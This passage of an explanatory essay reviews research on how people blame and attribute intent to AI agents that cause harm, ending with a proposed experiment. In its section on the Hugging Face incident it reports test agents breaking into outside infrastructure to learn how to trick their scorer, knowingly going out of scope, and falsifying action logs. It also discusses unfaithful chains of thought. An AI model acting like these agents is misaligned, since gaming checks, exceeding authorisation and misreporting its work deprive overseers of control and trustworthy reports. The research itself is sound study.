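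Across the three studies, an ordinary explanation made no detectable difference to how much people blamed the AI, its developer or the company or hospital using it. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the company or hospital, but not for the AI. People blamed all three more if the patient died, especially the hospital. In the groundwater story, the outcome affected judgments of the AI in the opposite direction (the inverse outcome effect).

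How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. Those who pointed to the machine's role in the decision blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, while those who rejected the idea gave it almost no blame. An average blame score for the AI can therefore combine two groups who disagree about whether blaming it makes sense.

People who blamed the machine blamed the developer no less, and if anything slightly more. Lima and colleagues also tried to make the hospital AI seem more autonomous by telling some participants that it had learned its priorities without explicit rules. This had little effect on how autonomous people thought it was and no detectable effect on blame.

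The kind of machine may explain some of the differences between studies. Joo collected data in early 2022 on programs that tag photos or recommend videos, and Lima and colleagues studied systems that make a single decision about a person. Carro and Lagnado's AI plans and carries out a robbery in which it hacks a bank. Their review of earlier work also finds that people tend to blame self-driving systems more than human drivers, but blame humans and AI about equally in healthcare. An agent that runs commands on a server is probably most like the AI that robs the bank, although its task is much less dramatic.

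### From one AI to all of them

Blame can also spread to machines that had no part in the harm. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports that when a chatbot assistant behaved immorally, people saw chatbot assistants in general as more capable of wrongdoing, less capable of acting well and less deserving of moral concern. A human assistant's immoral act affected judgements of human assistants in the same way.

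In a second experiment, the story named the wrongdoer and called it simply an AI or a human. The effect then persisted for AIs but not for humans, possibly because people see AIs as more similar to one another than humans are. The same effect could appear in the disk-space case if the survey team refused to give any agent access to its files again.

Judging one agent by another's failure may be reasonable if the two are similar. Two agents built on the same language model could well make the same mistake, so a failure by one is evidence about the other. It is much weaker evidence about an agent with a different model and stricter permissions. The experiment shows that people generalise from one agent to others, but not whether they take such differences into account.

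### The responsibility gap

All of these experiments measure whom people do blame. Philosophers have asked whom they *ought* to blame, and some think that the answer may sometimes be nobody. This is the *responsibility gap*, an argument that researchers usually trace to Andreas Matthias (2004). A simple version has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had some control over it and could have foreseen it.
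2. A machine that learns and acts for itself may do things that neither its developer nor its user could control or foresee.
3. The machine doesn't deserve blame either, because it has no moral understanding and can't grasp what it means to hurt someone.
4. A machine can therefore cause serious harm for which nobody deserves blame.

Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible even when the AI had chosen to hack the bank. But the responsibility gap concerns who deserves blame, and people can blame someone who doesn't deserve it. If they tend to do this whenever a machine causes harm, the gap is a greater danger to the people nearby. Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer without real control can become a scapegoat.

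The developer in Carro and Lagnado's stories is also a poor test of the argument. It ignored a warning or skipped tests that could have predicted the failure, so someone who believes in the gap would agree that it deserved blame. A better story would describe a developer who had run every reasonable test and a user who had given a sensible instruction and kept watch. The closest story is the one in which Brown only mentions his political plans. He still received 49.4 out of 100, which suggests that people will blame a human who had very little control.

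There are better objections to the argument's first and third steps. The first may demand too much foresight, since a developer who can't predict what an agent will do can still foresee that it might do something harmful, and can be at fault for releasing it with too few limits. The third is open to dispute because, as Lima and colleagues explain, some philosophers see blame as a social practice that people could extend to machines, conscious or not, if doing so served a useful purpose.

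In the disk-space case, a responsibility gap is unlikely if the engineer gave an untested agent permission to delete anything on a shared server. She could have predicted that it might delete the wrong folder, even though she could not have predicted that it would choose the survey folder. The argument for a gap is more convincing if she had restricted the agent to the build files, the developer had tested that restriction thoroughly, and the agent still found a way around it.

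Even then, somebody could have a duty to restore the data. Lima and colleagues asked separately who was responsible for making sure the AI's decision was correct, and people assigned this duty more to developers and users than to the AI. Before an agent starts work, an organisation can assign such duties, including the duty to pay for any damage, without deciding who would deserve the blame.

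## How far findings about human actors apply to AI agents

Most experiments on side effects and intention ask people to judge a human actor in a short story. Using them to predict how a reviewer will judge an AI agent requires four premises:

1. Reviewers apply the same concepts, such as "intentionally" and "wrong", to humans and agents.
2. The details that shape judgements of humans, such as what the actor knew and how he felt about the harm, also appear in an agent's record.
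3. People judge a real action trace much as they judge a short story about the same events.
4. Lay participants judge as the people who review agents do.

Predicting how a manager will judge an employee from a log of the employee's work would require the same premises about stories and lay participants. The premises about concepts and records raise problems specific to AI.

### Whether people use the same concepts

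The British experiment by Zhang and colleagues compared a human called Alice with four machines, each described differently. People judged the machines more like the human when the machines seemed more able to plan and act (agency), but not when they seemed more able to feel (experience). The change was larger for serious accidents than on average. For an accident with harm at 0.9 and intention at 0.1 on scales from 0 to 1, the published equations predict a wrongness of 0.56 for a low-agency machine, 0.44 for a high-agency machine and 0.40 for a human. The paper gives no margin of error for the average gaps, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

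We would expect this pattern if people had one way of judging wrongness and applied it more fully to actors that seem able to plan. An agent that spends an hour on a task and revises its plan as it works probably seems to have considerable agency, so findings about humans may fit it better than they fit a program that labels photos. How a company describes its agent could also matter. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could choose wording to influence how people judge a machine.

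The result for experience is less clear. For acts that seemed mostly unintentional, more experience appeared to make harm count for more in one of the two statistical models and for less in the other. Only the increase was significant. The effect is uncertain because its direction differs between the models, but this doesn't show that experience has no effect.

Experience, the capacity to feel, might also matter more for the Knobe effect than it did for Alice. The chairman's indifference is offensive because he could have cared about the environment, and caring seems closer to feeling than to planning. People who think an agent can't care about anything may not see its silence about the survey data as indifference.

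The equations also fit the human Alice better than the machines. Ratings of harm and intention explained about half of the variation in how wrong people found the human's actions, but only 27% for the machines. When the model also allowed for each participant's general harshness, it explained 53% for the human and 44% for the machines. So people seem to differ more in how harshly they judge machines overall than in how harshly they judge the human. The four descriptions don't explain this difference, because adding agency and experience to the equation raised the 27% by less than one percentage point. Average judgments of human actors may therefore be a poor guide to what any one reviewer will think of an agent.

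Findings about human actors seem more likely to apply to AI agents when people judge wrongness than when they judge intentionality. People judged the robot in the groundwater story more harshly if it knew about the pollution, as they did the human. However, the Knobe effect, the tendency to call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones, appears clearly for company boards but was missing for plainly mechanical robots.

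### Stated reasoning as evidence of intent

Knobe's readers know how the chairman feels because he says he doesn't care. They have little reason to doubt him, since a character in a story has only the attitudes the author gives him. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its *chain of thought*, the text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The trace may not include this text, and even if it does, the text may not describe what drove the action.

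*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often models mention hints that change their answers. Young gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, then added hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests that Young cites had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

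A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and omit most things. Either way, an engineer who reads only the final answer has much weaker evidence of what influenced the agent than one who reads the full reasoning.

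The results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from deleting folders, and the percentages depend partly on how cases are classified. In related work, Young found that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Still, the results suggest that if a trace shows the agent opening the survey team's note but its reasoning never mentions the note again, this omission is weak evidence that the note had no influence. A sentence in the reasoning such as "the team has no other copy" is better evidence that the agent had taken in the information.

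In a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If agents similarly mention foreseen harms more often than foreseen benefits, traces of harmful actions will contain more evidence of foresight than traces of helpful ones. Reviewers might then call more harms intentional just because they had better evidence, which could be mistaken for the Knobe effect. This is speculative, since it rests on one model and a different kind of task. Chairman experiments avoid the problem by making foresight equally explicit in both stories.

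### Knowing about a harm and accepting it

When the chairman hears about the harm and starts the programme anyway, readers can infer that he accepts the harm. This inference is less reliable for an AI agent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases from a simulated navigation task in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked, then chose that direction. Walking into a wall gained it nothing, so the model seems to have failed to use what it had just reported, rather than accepted a drawback for some benefit.

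*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the agents it tested generally carried out the decision they stated, but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning. In the disk-space case, an agent might write that the survey data are irreplaceable, decide to delete the folder, and delete it. A reviewer used to judging people would find that callous, but a mistake in getting from the fact to the decision could produce the same trace.

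The paper also found that the measured mismatch between stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold depending on how the stated decision was extracted. One method took the last phrase in the free text that looked like a decision, and another used an explicit label. A reviewer who skims a long chain of thought for the decision may similarly see a contradiction where there is none. Asking the agent to label its decision before acting would help avoid this.

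Stated reasoning still has some value. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, and compares the effect of giving a model part of its reasoning with that of giving it neutral filler. The content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence on the decision. Disrupting the format also changed decisions, so a test without the filler comparison would have exaggerated that influence. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) is more pessimistic about agents, citing evidence that their plans and their reasons for using a tool can be justifications after the fact. But Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can help a monitor catch bad behaviour even if it is an imperfect account of the model's computation.

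A reviewer can therefore use an agent's chain of thought as evidence of intent, roughly as they would use an employee's explanation. It can be informative, but the reviewer still needs to check it against what the agent did, whereas readers of the chairman vignette can take his "I don't care at all" as true.

### What investigators concluded about the Hugging Face agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each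 other, which is more evidence about an agent's motives than most reviewers will ever have.

The investigators had an AI model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
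| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand the *scorer*, the program that would mark their work, or to get its code. For about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, more than to steal answers.

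The agents' actions before the attack support this conclusion. They had already worked out how to generate the required answers, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Someone who saw only the attack might easily have assumed that they wanted the answers. The agents' reasoning explained why they would still want to break in when they already had them.

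The investigators also found strong evidence that agents often knew the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents hesitated on ethical grounds, and one declined to take part, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did.

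Unlike the chairman, the agents didn't say they were indifferent to the party they harmed, Hugging Face. They recognised a limit and gave a reason for crossing it. If people call a harm intentional because the actor knowingly broke a norm, they would find evidence of that in the transcripts, but they would have to infer the agents' attitude to the harm if their judgment depends on it. The cases also differ because the agents broke in to get information, whereas the environmental harm in the chairman's case was a side effect of making money.

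METR is frank about the weaknesses of the evidence:

- The investigators did not have time to inspect the motive labels in detail. They also thought that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, so the split between 60% and 30% is less reliable than the finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer.
- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications that METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.
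- The model that analysed the transcripts, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved.

These agents falsified the log of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it, but they showed no sign of tampering with their reasoning. This reverses reviewers' usual assumption that the log is more trustworthy than an agent's account of its reasons.

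The analysis model's bias in the agents' favor is harder to correct for. In one case, an agent had disguised something malicious with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the case, it said that the first analysis might have *overstated* the concern. METR warns that its picture of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable.

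### From stories to recordings

People who read a vignette are told about the harm, but a reviewer of a trace has to find it. The programmers who checked an agent's code fixed only 39% of its silent defects. Suppose 80% of people would call the loss of the survey data intentional if they knew about it. If 39% of reviewers find the loss and judge it as everyone else would, only about 31% of all reviewers will report an intentional loss. A vignette study could therefore measure accurately how people judge the loss and still greatly overestimate how many reviewers will object.

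Recordings of real agents are a more realistic test than stories. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people recordings of agents trying to repair harm they had caused. In one of the 50 tasks, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. Thirty people each judged ten pairs of recordings. For each pair, they read what had gone wrong, watched two agents try to fix it, described what each agent had completed, and chose the better response.

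Participants who watched an agent work could be unsure what it had done, whereas readers of a vignette would have been told. One participant thought that an agent had taken a while to delete a misleading tweet, then admitted to being unsure whether it had deleted the tweet at all.

The study also gives some evidence about whether judgements of text carry over to recordings. In an earlier stage, 230 people made 1,130 comparisons between written plans for repairing harm. Li and colleagues used these to train a small model to predict which plan people would prefer, then had it choose a plan for an agent to carry out. People who watched the recordings preferred the resulting work to that of an agent without the model's help an estimated 67% of the time.

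The evidence that people's judgements of the written plans predict their judgements of the recordings is still weak. The unaided agent also lacked a plan chosen from ten candidates, and such a plan might have helped it no matter who chose it. A fairer comparison is with an agent whose plan came from a language model following a written list of criteria. In that comparison, people preferred the plan chosen by the trained model about 56.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

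People agreed little about the written plans. Two people independently judged 130 of the pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.15, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. If both plans in a pair were equally likely to win, a kappa of 0.15 would mean that two people chose the same plan about 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

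Li and colleagues see this as genuine disagreement about values, such as whether speed matters more than thoroughness. Some of it may be, since people tended to prefer fast, focused plans, and the qualities that mattered varied with the situation. For example, autonomy and communication mattered more in scenarios about mental health support. But hurried or careless answers would also lower kappa. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs a week later would help separate disagreement about values from careless answers, because people with settled values should make the same choice both times.

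Even the recordings don't test the judgements that matter most in the disk-space case. Participants read about the harm before watching, so they didn't have to find it, and they judged the repair instead of the harmful act. They were also told to ignore failed attempts, which is sensible for comparing repairs, but failed attempts are often good evidence of what an actor intended.

### Lay participants and real reviewers

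The recordings study recruited people in the United States who had a degree and said they had programming skills. They probably understood the recordings better than a random member of the public. But Li and colleagues did not compare them with people who lacked those skills, or with professional evaluators. No published experiment seems to compare how experts and lay people judge the same harmful action by an AI agent.

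The evidence from other settings is indirect. Skill affects what reviewers find, since the more skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects, but it may have less effect on how they judge a harm they know about. Legal experts still rated very bad side effects as more intentional than somewhat bad ones, and managers in the German study of the chairman showed a larger Knobe effect than other people. But neither result involved a machine, and an evaluator who understands how language models work may be more reluctant to say that a model "knew" something.

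The reviewer may also be another AI system. METR's investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so AI agents did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The humans often judged events from a summary, as someone reading a vignette does, but an unreliable model wrote the summary and might have left out the harm.

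### An experiment that would test the argument directly

The most useful experiment would show all participants the same trace but vary who they think produced it. The trace could be about 40 commands from the informed deletion, including the one that opens the survey team's note and the one that deletes the folder. Half the participants would believe that a human contractor typed the commands, and half that an AI agent ran them. Half of each group would see a sentence at the top disclosing the data loss, and the rest would have to find it themselves.

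Measuring the Knobe effect also requires a helpful side effect. In a second trace, the note would warn of a virus in the folder, as in the earlier example, so that deleting the folder saves the data. That gives eight versions:

| | Contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data lost, result disclosed | 1 | 2 |
| Data lost, result left to be found | 3 | 4 |
| Data saved, result disclosed | 5 | 6 |
| Data saved, result left to be found | 7 | 8 |

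The trace has to be believable for both a human and an AI agent. It should leave out the time of each command, because an agent can open a note and delete a folder faster than most people could read the note. It should also leave out stated reasoning at first, since people rarely explain themselves while typing commands.

Participants would first answer an open question, such as "What did this work change, and who else needs to know?" Their answers would show whether they had found the side effect without the question revealing that there was one. Everyone would then learn what happened to the data. On separate scales, they would rate whether the actor caused that result intentionally, how wrong the action was, and how much blame or praise the actor, the engineer and, if the actor was an AI agent, its developer deserved.

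Telling everyone about the loss before the ratings lets the researchers include all participants, which keeps the randomly assigned groups comparable. If they compared only the people who had found the loss with those who read about it at the top, they would be comparing unusually careful readers with readers of all kinds. However, people who have just learned that they missed the loss may be keen to blame the actor for hiding it, which could skew their ratings.

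The study would need to be fairly large. Suppose that when the actor is a contractor, 80% of people call the loss intentional and 20% call the rescue intentional, and that when the actor is an agent, the figures are 65% and 25%. The Knobe effect would then be 60 points for the contractor and 40 for the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that 20-point difference at the usual .05 threshold, the study would need about 145 people per version, or 1,160 in all. With the same numbers of people, it could also test whether people find the harm more often in an agent's trace than in a contractor's, but it would usually detect a difference only of about 16 points or more.

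A follow-up could cover the remaining premises with two additions. The first is a line such as "The survey data will go, but the release matters more", presented as a comment the contractor typed or as reasoning the agent wrote. The second is a group of professional evaluators, who could read only the two harmful versions attributed to the agent because they are harder to recruit.

| Premise | Result that would support it |
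|---|---|
| Same concepts | The Knobe effect is about as large for the agent as for the contractor |
| Same cues in the record | The added line changes judgements of both actors by about the same amount |
| Stories predict judgements of traces | People who had to look for the harm rate the actor much as those who read about it at the start do |
| Lay participants resemble reviewers | Evaluators and lay participants find the harm about equally often and give similar ratings |

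Researchers need to define "about as large" in advance, for example as a difference of less than 15 points. Otherwise, a study too small to detect a difference could be mistaken for evidence that people judge humans and AI agents alike.

The experiment would show whether people treat an agent's stated reason as they treat a person's. Researchers would have to study the model itself to find out whether that reason actually led to the deletion, because participants' judgments can't show this.
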